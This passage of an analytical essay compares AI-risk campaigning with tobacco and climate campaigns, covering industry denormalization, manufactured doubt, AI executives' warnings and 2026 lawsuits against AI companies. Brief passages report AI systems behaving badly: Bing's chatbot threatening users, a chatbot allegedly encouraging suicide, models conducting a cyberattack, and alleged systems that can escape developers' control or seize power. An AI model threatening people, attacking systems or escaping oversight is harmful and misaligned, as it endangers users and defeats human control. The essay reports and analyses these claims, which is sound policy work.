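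Randomized trials can isolate the effect of the message, and their results are worse for the theory. In three trials, researchers showed school students different kinds of anti-smoking advertisements and then asked whether they intended to smoke. Advertisements about the industry's manipulation did not reduce that intention in any of the trials, but advertisements about smokers' unhappy lives reduced it in one, which was conducted with high school students in Virginia.

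The trials may have been too brief to be a fair test. Students watched for a few minutes, not for years as television audiences do, and only 34% of the Virginia students correctly identified the advertisements about the industry. Longer exposure had mixed results in Australia, where researchers surveyed people who had just seen *The Insider*, a film about the tobacco industry's dishonesty. Viewers thought less of the industry's executives and were less inclined to smoke, but the effect on smoking disappeared when the researchers included people who had replied late.

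By the end of 2010, at least 60 peer-reviewed papers had reported 56 separate studies of industry denormalization. Researchers who reviewed them concluded that there was robust evidence that the strategy reduces smoking among young people and encourages smokers to think about quitting. They found mixed results on whether it changes young people's intentions to smoke, or anyone's views of the industry and its regulation. They had to leave out California because its evaluators had not assessed the attack on the industry separately from the rest of the programme.

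"Robust" seems generous, because two-thirds of the 56 studies were cross-sectional, meaning they did not follow the same people over time, and only four were randomized trials. The foundation that ran the truth campaign also funded 12 of the studies that evaluated it.

The evidence on laws is even weaker. Smokers who think about tobacco companies' conduct are more likely to support regulating the industry, but laws also shape attitudes, as Voigt observed of smoking bans. Hammond and colleagues found that smokers who lived with tighter smoking restrictions were more hostile to the companies. Hanley-Jones and colleagues argue that plain packets and bans on shop displays also make smoking seem less normal.

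### Philip Morris considers leaving tobacco

Millions of pages of internal papers from Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, later made public through lawsuits, show that its executives were worried. In the company's own polls, it scored lower than Exxon even after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. At a meeting in 1991, image consultants compared its business to prostitution and drug trafficking. After Philip Morris bought the food company Kraft in 1988, one employee asked whether food customers should really know that a cigarette company owned it.

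In 1990 Philip Morris's vice chairman, R. W. Murray, wrote that tobacco could be a dying industry and that the company's future lay mainly in food. He proposed spending two years improving the climate for the business. If that failed, he wrote, the company should "get rid of the tobacco business". In 1994 managers took the board a formal plan to split the food companies from tobacco. All the senior managers supported it, including the chief executive, Michael Miles, who had come from Kraft.

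Miles blamed hostile news coverage, many lawsuits and a boycott of Kraft products by the activist group INFACT. There was also a financial motive. Investors paid less for a dollar of tobacco profit than for a dollar of food profit, so each food company lost value as soon as Philip Morris bought it. Stock analysts told the company that their clients paid about 40% less for its shares because they feared it would start losing in court.

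On its lawyers' advice, Philip Morris withdrew the plan after a month. Miles stepped down soon afterwards, two tobacco executives took over, and the idea of leaving tobacco seems never to have come up seriously again. The episode is good evidence that public disgust can influence a company's board, though fear of lawsuits may have mattered as much. The split would not have closed any cigarette factories. If Philip Morris had sold Marlboro outright, a rival such as RJ Reynolds would have been eager to buy it.

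The company repaired its image instead. In 1997 it conceded that smoking is addictive "under some definitions", a change that *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* attributes to defeats in court and collapsing public opinion. *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* describes PM21, a programme launched in 1999 that advertised the company's gifts to charities for homeless people and victims of domestic abuse. The company also ran its own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", and teenagers who had seen it tended to think better of tobacco companies.

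These efforts did not work quickly. By 2000 the company's own research still placed it among the least trusted corporations in the country, according to *'Public enemy no. 1'*. In 2001 it announced that the parent company would become the Altria Group, a name that would somewhat distance its reputation from its cigarettes.

Some researchers see such reactions as a sign that industry denormalization works, reasoning that companies protest most about what hurts them. But cigarette makers also fight smoking bans and taxes, so their protests are a poor guide to which measure hurts them most.

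Philip Morris International, now a separate company that sells its cigarettes outside the United States, has gone further and promised a "smoke-free" future. *Analysis of Philip Morris International's 'aspirational' target for its 2025 cigarette shipments* reports that the company shipped 707 billion cigarettes in 2019 and aimed to ship fewer than 550 billion in 2025, so it could have met its target while still shipping half a trillion that year.

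A tobacco company can lose customers and public respect for decades and still make a great deal of money from the remaining smokers. Altria earned $2.518 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *Altria Group Inc. Announces Rise In Q3 Income* (2026). That was about 46% of its revenue, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Altria Q3 2026* (2026) puts at $5.44 billion, although $228 million of the income came from a stake in the brewer AB InBev. Altria raised its profit forecast for the year even though its American cigarette shipments fell by about 4%.

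### Sparing the AI user

Blaming the companies suited anti-tobacco campaigns partly because so many smokers were unhappy with the product. In Hammond and colleagues' first survey, 74% of smokers intended to quit. Many would agree with campaigners who told them that a company had trapped them. Most people who use AI models seem satisfied and have no wish to stop, so they would probably be baffled to be called victims of the product.

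Second-hand smoke may be a closer parallel. It gave nonsmokers a grievance, because other people's cigarettes endangered them without their consent. AI campaigners already complain that nobody outside the companies agreed to the risks of superintelligence, and on that view users are bystanders too. But the smoke came from smokers, so the message also turned people against them. An AI campaign might also struggle to keep blame off users, since their subscriptions help pay for the next model.

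Exposing AI companies' conduct might also have less effect than campaigners hope. If people already expect technology companies to rush and cut corners, they may find news that one shortened its safety tests as ordinary as those Russian adults found bribery.

The biggest difference is that lower use would achieve less for AI campaigners. Every teenager who didn't start smoking was a success even if no law changed. When someone gives up a chatbot, its maker loses some revenue, but investors can still fund the attempt to build superintelligence. AI campaigners would therefore need public blame to lead to laws, and the tobacco studies offer the least evidence for that step.

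## Manufactured doubt, and an industry that warns about itself

The tobacco companies are most notorious for denying for decades that cigarettes cause disease. Manufactured doubt is an industry's deliberate effort to make settled or strengthening evidence of harm look uncertain. Honest scientists also express doubt, often with good reason. But an honest sceptic can say what evidence would change her mind, publishes results that contradict her view, and says the same things in private as in public. A company that manufactures doubt chooses the conclusion first and then looks for experts to support it. People who hear only the public statements may be unable to tell honest doubt from manufactured doubt.

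### How the tobacco companies did it

In mid-December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and according to PBS's *A Council of War*, the executives feared for the existence of their industry. They asked the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton for a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette'". In a memo on 24 December, the firm called the link to cancer "a serious problem of public relations". According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, persuaded the executives that supporting science was better than shunning it, because they could then fund sceptics and keep a controversy going.

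On 4 January 1954 the companies published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers*, an advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers and reached about 43 million people. It said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. The companies called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity". They kept a reasonable tone, granting that the doctors behind the worrying experiments were respectable and asking only for more research.

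Some tobacco executives may have been sincere. One of the industry's lawyers recalled that many of them expected the cancer claims to prove false. But in 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at RJ Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between smoking and cancer. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist visited leading researchers in the United States and Canada and reported that all but one of them believed smoking causes lung cancer. The industry continued its denials for about forty years after that, and it is hard to see them as honest disagreement.

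The research committee had its offices one floor below Hill & Knowlton's in the Empire State Building. Judge Gladys Kessler, who heard the US government's case against the industry, later called it "a sophisticated public relations vehicle". The committee eventually gave scientists more than $300 million, mostly to study subjects other than smoking. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* lists the research areas that the committee's scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, named in 1959: heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. Little testified in 1960 that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke causes cancer. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists it funded said that their work had anything to do with smoking and health. The grants still helped the companies, which could say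 that they had spent millions looking for proof and found none.

The tobacco industry's most quoted sentence, "Doubt is our product," comes from a 1969 proposal at Brown & Williamson, the maker of Kool cigarettes. The writer considered doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* guesses that the writer was a marketing supervisor. The plan was to print text about smoking and health in cigarette advertisements, and the company tested some of these advertisements with focus groups.

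The papers filed with the line, which people often treat as a confession, oddly include the objective of freeing millions of people from "the false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer. The writer either believed that cigarettes were safe or was keeping up the pretence among colleagues. Fred Panzer, who worked for the industry's Tobacco Institute, described the strategy more plainly in a 1972 memo that SourceWatch quotes from a court opinion. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

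### What Exxon knew

In 2015 journalists reported that Exxon's scientists had been warning its executives about global warming since the late 1970s. To test the company's science, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for projections of future temperatures and compared each one with the temperatures that followed. They found 16 projections, made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12, usually with outside researchers, and had taken the other four from other people's work.

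On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as those of academic and government scientists. Ten of the 16 were consistent with the warming that occurred, four forecast too little and two too much. Even scientists who understand the climate well can miss if people burn more or less fuel than they assumed. After allowing for that, 12 of the 16 were consistent.

Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is 100% for a perfect forecast and 0% for one that does no better than assuming temperatures will stay the same. The company's own models averaged 72%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988, which helped make global warming a political issue, scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's scientists rejected the idea of a coming ice age and correctly expected that human-caused warming would first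 be detectable around the year 2000.

ExxonMobil's executives instead told the public that climate science was uncertain. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In a 2005 television interview, he brought up sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still citing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change in 2013.

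ExxonMobil replied to the study that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, according to the news report *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. This is partly true. Five of the 12 documents with projections were papers in scientific journals, so the company did not keep all of its science secret, and Supran and colleagues say that it knew about as much as government scientists did. But the reply doesn't explain why Raymond said that nobody could make reasonable predictions when his company's scientists had been making them for about twenty years. Supran and Oreskes are not neutral, since both have supported divestment and advised on lawsuits against oil companies, but the projections and temperature records are public, so anyone can check the comparison.

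### Why the denials did so much damage

A company that unknowingly sells a dangerous product has made a mistake, but one that knows of the danger and denies it is lying. People can condemn that lie without understanding epidemiology or climate models, just by comparing the company's internal memos with its press releases. Lawsuits and leaks later made that comparison possible for tobacco companies, and it became possible for oil companies largely through journalism.

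The lie also shifted responsibility for the harm toward the companies. Someone who smokes after hearing a fair account of the evidence has arguably accepted the risk, but smokers who believed the Frank Statement never had the chance to, which gave them a grievance against the companies. Voters who believed Raymond were in a similar position when deciding whether to support climate laws.

Campaigners adopted the slogan #ExxonKnew, and politicians began to compare oil companies with tobacco companies. Supran and colleagues list dozens of lawsuits, hearings in the US Congress and the European Parliament, and a 2022 finding by the Philippine human rights commission that large fossil fuel producers had engaged in "willful obfuscation" of climate science. These were mostly efforts to punish deception or recover damages, so they are weaker evidence that exposing the lie led anyone to limit oil production.

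### AI leaders who call for a slowdown

The leaders of AI companies have done almost the opposite of what the cigarette makers did in 1954. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 19,000-word essay on AI. According to Semafor, it warned that AI might seize power, help autocrats repress people or help individuals make bioweapons.

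The warnings became more specific that summer. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably.

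Amodei followed this in November with proposals for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he also disclosed a training delay.

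People disagree about whether these warnings are sincere, whether they are a form of marketing, and whether they amount to an admission of guilt.

**Sincerity.** Amodei points out that he was working on AI's risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed, when he had no product to promote. He says his company's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. The employees' letter is also evidence that the warnings are sincere, because 1,100 people are harder to coordinate than one publicity department, although many of them may own shares in their companies. If a company delayed training for safety reasons and lost something by it, that would be better evidence than either.

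Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Slowing everyone down may also help Anthropic keep its lead, so the proposal could be both sincere and profitable. Amodei's request for binding law partly addresses Karpf's objection, since it would give the government a power that Anthropic could not ignore, but it leaves open who would write the law.

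*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI executives, who direct attention to future harm, with the cigarette makers at the Plaza Hotel, who asked for more evidence of present harm. In March 2023 Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of the executives who signed observed it. At the time, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. She has since pushed to weaken the Act.

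The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but von der Leyen could have had other reasons, such as fear that Europe would fall behind. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was any secret meeting and thinks executives more likely noticed how well the message worked. His theory also depends on warnings about catastrophe distracting people from present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments did not find this effect. The theory fits 2023 better than 2026, because a company that wanted only voluntary rules would be unwise to propose giving the government power to stop its training.

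The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls AI companies' warnings about their own technology "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing while "less cautious" car makers exist. Newport argues that companies that believe their own warnings must stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that companies that don't believe them are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He thinks companies can build useful AI products without that danger, and wants them to behave like ordinary consumer businesses.

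One of Newport's readers replied that oil companies in the 1970s also knew of a grave danger and carried on because of the money. This is a good objection to Newport's inference because it shows that a company can believe in a danger and keep causing it. But it doesn't defend an AI developer, which would do better to argue that less careful rivals would take its place.

A warning that is good publicity may still be true. A burglar alarm salesman has a financial motive to exaggerate local crime, but police records will show whether he is right. Campaigners who call the extinction warnings hype still have to show that the danger is small.

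AI executives have said publicly that their industry could cause a catastrophe, and they continue to build AI. For people who already fear superintelligence, these warnings are evidence, like Exxon's memos, that the industry knows about the danger, and no lawsuit was needed to obtain them. Campaigners can quote the executives to anyone who thinks the fear comes only from outsiders.

AI companies have two replies. The first is that admitting a risk is different from admitting wrongdoing. A surgeon who warns a patient that an operation might kill him is behaving well, and Amodei argues that the size of the danger depends on how carefully people build AI. The second is that being open about the danger avoids the deception that made the tobacco companies' conduct so shocking. Amodei published his warnings in a 19,000-word essay, so nobody can expose him as having hidden them.

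The comparison with surgery fails in one respect, because a patient can refuse the operation. Someone who reads the warning on a cigarette packet can also decide not to smoke. People warned about superintelligence can't opt out, so the warning doesn't mean they have accepted the risk. Still, "they told us and did it anyway" is a less familiar accusation than "they lied". Listeners have to judge whether the risk is worth taking, which they didn't have to do with the tobacco memos. A closer parallel to Exxon would be a company whose internal estimates of the danger were much higher than its public ones, or one that hid alarming test results.

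The charge that AI executives' warnings are marketing and the charge that they are an admission also undermine each other. If the warnings are hype, the executives have admitted nothing, and if they are an admission, calling them hype helps the companies by making the danger seem imaginary. Critics of present-day AI harms tend to make the first charge and opponents of superintelligence the second, so a coalition of the two would give the public contradictory reasons to distrust the same statements.

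### Industry money and AI research

Technology companies can warn about future catastrophe and still cast doubt on harm their products may be doing now. Kayser-Bril reports that in a court case in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compare how large technology companies fund universities with how tobacco companies did. They argue that such funding can make a company look responsible, influence universities' decisions and the questions individual scientists ask, and help the company find sympathetic academics. NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had at least two large technology companies among its top sponsors every year from 2015. All but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organizer with a current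 or recent tie to such a company. The exception was a workshop on financial services, whose organizers included the heads of AI at four big banks.

Abdalla and Abdalla say that historians know the tobacco companies' intentions only because lawsuits released the documents, and that nobody can yet prove the same intentions in technology companies. They also say they chose the comparison partly to make use of readers' disgust at tobacco money. The comparison is an effective way to make computer scientists notice a conflict of interest, but the disgust comes from what tobacco companies did with their funding, and Abdalla and Abdalla cannot show that technology companies do the same with theirs. Guest (2026) goes further in *We've been here before!* and argues that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public. Her case rests largely on how other industries behaved, which is more a reason for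 suspicion than evidence that AI companies are lying.

Funding can distort research without anyone being dishonest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose honest views already suit it. Those scientists then publish more and get better jobs, which makes their views seem more common than they otherwise would.

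Companies can also ask for stronger proof of harm than of benefit. In one internal study of users' well-being, Meta counted a benefit as real if there was less than a 10% probability of seeing such a result by chance. In research with outside academics on the 2020 American election, the researchers used a stricter standard. They found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% after people left the platform, with a 1.5% probability of seeing such a result by chance. Correcting for the number of effects they had tested raised that probability to 7.6%, and they reported the result as not significant, although it would have met the 10% standard. The correction is good statistical practice, but it should not be applied to possible harms and omitted for benefits.

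Most of the examples from Bak-Coleman and colleagues concern social media, particularly Meta. Frontier AI companies have some of the same advantages, because they hold the data on how people use their models and employ many of the people who know most about those models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says that when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Outsiders therefore learned less than Microsoft did, without anyone having to deny anything.

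### Fighting doubt when experts disagree

Casper and colleagues argue that opponents of AI regulation are repeating a "deny and delay" strategy from the debates about tobacco and climate change. They print three quotations without names and ask readers to guess the subject. The quotations come from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic in 1990, and members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill, in 2024. All of them asked for better evidence before anyone acted. Casper and colleagues also found that a prominent article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. A note later added to the article said that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

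The missing disclosures are a fair complaint. The similar wording is weaker evidence, since honest people also ask for evidence in much the same words. Casper and colleagues accept this and warn against treating everyone who uses the phrase as part of one group. The people they quote include the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that estimates of the risk from AGI are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them. A campaigner who called Narayanan and Kapoor merchants of doubt would be accusing them of bad faith for a view they defend openly and in detail.

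A forecast of human extinction from AI can't be checked until it is too late to act, which is a serious difference from the earlier campaigns. Doctors could count the deaths from smoking, and Supran and colleagues could compare Exxon's projections with measured temperatures. Casper and colleagues reply that a good record can mislead, and give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded. That is a reason to act before there is proof, but it doesn't show how likely the disaster is, which experts dispute.

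Campaigners can still oppose manufactured doubt without pretending that the experts agree. They can demand that researchers disclose who pays them, that companies publish unfavourable test results, and that outside scientists get access to models and data. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulators, all meant to help people find and study AI's risks. People who disagree about extinction can support such rules, because those who think the danger is exaggerated have as much reason to want good evidence as those who fear it.

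They also offer a way to tell honest sceptics from dishonest ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because, he said, AI policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Yet as Soares describes it, the bill would mainly have made companies report on safety, which is one way to get such evidence. Newsom's defenders could say that companies' own reports would be poor evidence, or that the bill had other drawbacks. But a company that opposes every rule because there is too little evidence, and also opposes every rule that would produce more, is doing what the cigarette makers did.

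## Lawsuits and the forced release of internal documents

Lawsuits were the main way the public learned what tobacco executives had known. A business can usually refuse to show its files to a journalist, but an American court can order it to show them to someone who sues it. During the stage of a lawsuit called discovery, each side must hand over relevant internal documents, and witnesses may have to answer questions under oath.

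Discovery can damage an industry even if the plaintiff loses. An embarrassing memo makes news, and it may give other lawyers new grounds to sue. Proof that a company knew its product was addictive, for example, can turn a complaint about a dangerous product into one about fraud. As claims multiply, the company may settle, and the money can pay for campaigns against it, as tobacco settlement money did for the national "truth" advertisements. This process stops if a judge dismisses the case before discovery, or if the parties settle and keep the documents secret.

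### Smokers' failed suits

Smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954. Over the next forty years, they and their families filed more than 800 claims. They won only two at trial, and higher courts overturned both. The companies argued both that nobody had proved cigarettes caused the plaintiff's cancer and that the plaintiff had known the risks and chosen to smoke. These arguments were hard to reconcile, but a juror had to accept only one of them. The companies also refused to settle and contested every procedural point. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for RJ Reynolds, paraphrasing General Patton, wrote that the defense had won by making the other side spend all its money.

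The best-known plaintiff was Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who started smoking as a teenager in the 1940s and died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000 from the cigarette maker Liggett, the first damages any jury had awarded over a smoker's death. But the jurors put 80% of the responsibility on Cipollone. An appeals court threw out the award, and in 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal warning labels shielded the companies from some claims, though not from claims of fraud. The family dropped the case soon afterwards, but the ruling gave other lawyers a good reason to search the companies' files for evidence of lying.

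### The Brown & Williamson papers and the state suits

On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. About three weeks later, *The New York Times* began reporting on internal papers from Brown & Williamson. In one, from 1963, the company's general counsel wrote that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

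The source was Merrell Williams, a paralegal in Louisville, Kentucky. A law firm had hired him to sort documents for Brown & Williamson's defence against smokers' lawsuits, and he secretly copied thousands of pages. No judge had ordered their release, but he would never have seen them without the lawsuits. An anonymous sender also mailed about 4,000 pages to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. Brown & Williamson went to court to get those pages back and lost, and the university put them online in July 1995.

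Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco industry in May 1994 to recover what the state had spent treating poor patients with smoking-related diseases. He summed up his argument as "you caused the health crisis, you pay for it". Almost every other state followed (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). In 1997 Liggett, unlike the other companies, admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and agreed to hand over internal papers.

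The states had several advantages over individual smokers who sued. The companies could not argue that a state had brought its losses on itself by choosing to smoke. A state also did not have to prove what had caused any one patient's cancer, because statisticians could estimate smoking's share of its medical bills. The states had the companies' internal documents, and many hired private lawyers who worked for a share of the winnings and pooled their resources, so the companies could no longer count on exhausting the other side.

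The states' legal theory was weaker than the outcome suggests. Federal appeals courts rejected similar suits by union health funds because they considered the funds' losses too indirect, and no state's suit ever reached a jury verdict. The companies settled mainly because a few large defeats might have bankrupted them. Their investors, who had long worried about the lawsuits, also wanted certainty.

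### The Minnesota archive

Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued tobacco companies in August 1994. Their lawyers concentrated on getting documents. They obtained the companies' computer indexes and eventually about 35 million pages, which filled depositories in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. The companies tried to withhold many papers as confidential legal advice. The judge ruled that confidentiality does not cover advice that helps a client commit fraud, and in April 1998 the US Supreme Court declined to block the release of about 39,000 of the disputed documents.

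The trial in St Paul began in January 1998. In May, just before the jury was due to deliberate, the companies agreed to pay the state $6.1 billion. Humphrey also insisted that the documents stay open to the public. The University of California, San Francisco now runs an online archive of more than 14 million industry documents, which researchers have used to reconstruct decades of strategy, including Philip Morris's plan to leave tobacco. The industry would have been disgraced much less, for about the same money, if Minnesota had settled without making the documents public.

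### The Master Settlement Agreement

In 1997 the companies and a group of attorneys general proposed a national deal worth $368.5 billion, which also provided for federal regulation of cigarettes. The deal needed an act of Congress, and the Senate bill died in June 1998. On 23 November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers instead signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. The other four states, Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota, had already settled separately for about $40 billion.

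The companies promised the 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, with further payments after that for as long as they sell cigarettes. The sum varies with the number of cigarettes they ship, so state budgets came to depend partly on continued smoking. In return, the states dropped their claims. The agreement also changed how the companies could behave:

- They could no longer use cartoon characters, billboards or advertisements on public transport, sell clothing with brand names on it, or pay to place cigarettes in films.
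- They could not aim marketing at young people, and each company could sponsor events under only one brand name a year.
- They had to close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, the later name of the committee founded after the Plaza Hotel meeting.
- They had to put the documents from the state suits on public websites and pay for the foundation that ran the truth campaign.

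The companies had consented to these limits, so they could not easily challenge them as violations of free speech. The attorneys general had won restrictions that Congress had just failed to pass. But smokers bore much of the cost, because the largest companies raised their prices by about 45 cents a packet immediately after the deal.

The agreement also barred the new foundation from the "vilification" of any company. Lorillard, one of the four cigarette makers, argued that the foundation's "truth" advertisements broke this rule. Delaware's supreme court ruled for the foundation in 2006, but by then the largest payments to it had ended. Other industries that agree to fund their critics will probably also try to control what those critics say.

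### The racketeering ruling

In 1999 the US government sued the major cigarette companies under a racketeering law that Congress wrote mainly to fight organized crime. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Kessler ruled in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about disease, addiction, second-hand smoke, "light" cigarettes and marketing to young people. She wrote that they had sold a lethal product "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success".

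Kessler banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. The companies contested the wording, and the corrections did not begin to appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017. The government had also sought $280 billion of the companies' past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the law allowed only orders to prevent future violations.

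The ruling and the law that followed suggest that disgrace helped bring about restrictions on tobacco. Congress had failed to pass a major tobacco law in 1998, and in 2009 it gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes. It listed Kessler's finding that the companies were still marketing to young people among its formal reasons for the law. But Philip Morris also supported the law, which its smaller rivals thought would protect its lead, so disgrace was not the only cause.

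### Climate suits against oil companies

American cities, counties and states have tried to repeat this success with oil companies. In 2011 the US Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit to make power companies cut their emissions, ruling that Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. Since 2017 local governments have relied on state law instead. They usually allege that oil companies deceived the public, and ask for money to cover the cost of floods, fires and rising seas.

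The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018. According to the City of Boulder's *U.S. Supreme Court Hears Boulder Climate Case*, the two governments want to hold the companies responsible for knowingly contributing to climate change while concealing the dangers of their products. Colorado's supreme court allowed the suit to proceed in 2025. The companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, arguing that federal law rules out state claims over emissions that cross state and national borders.

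The Court heard the case on 5 October 2026. Thakore and Kim (2026) report in *Supreme court hears Boulder climate case* that the Trump administration urged the Court to end the suit. Some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments, according to Drugmand (2026) in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*. However, justices' questions are an unreliable guide to their votes. Kusnetz (2026) notes in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead.

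Mississippi settled with tobacco companies three years after it sued them, while Boulder has spent eight years arguing about whether it may sue oil companies. This suggests that a rich industry can keep a case away from a jury for many years. Cases that reach trial can also fail. New York's attorney general obtained millions of pages from ExxonMobil and accused it of misleading investors about the cost of climate rules, but a judge ruled in 2019 that she had not proved it.

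Climate plaintiffs also find it harder than tobacco plaintiffs to trace their losses to particular companies. Smoking causes most lung cancer, whereas a flood may have several causes, and the carbon dioxide from one company's oil mixes with everyone else's. So far the suits have done more to publicize the charge of deception than to make companies pay.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy while knowing that it was dangerous, and that the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint contains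 ten counts, including negligence, fraud and public nuisance, and requests penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

These allegations about a consumer product concern frontier development only indirectly. But on 28 September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. That request was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the filing and promised not to resume until it had more safeguards. If the filing caused the pause, a lawsuit achieved in weeks what campaigners had sought for years. However, OpenAI was also under investigation for a cyberattack by its own models, so the pause may have had another cause. It was also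 voluntary, so OpenAI could end it at any time.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mostly over harm to children and misleading claims about safety. Some of the states also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. The suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) presents the settlement as part of the same widening scrutiny by the states.

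Florida's complaint is also an early example of one AI case using documents from another. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission, and at the trial in May, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read from his diary. In an entry about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, he had written, "Making the money for us sounds great and all." Florida quoted the line less than a month later. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes how more than 50 organizations used evidence from the same trial to ask California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the deal that had let OpenAI restructure.

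### The nonprofits' suit to halt frontier AI

In the most ambitious suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

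The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They allege five unlawful practices: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AGI or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The first two allegations concern the companies' purpose, so better safety tests would not answer them.

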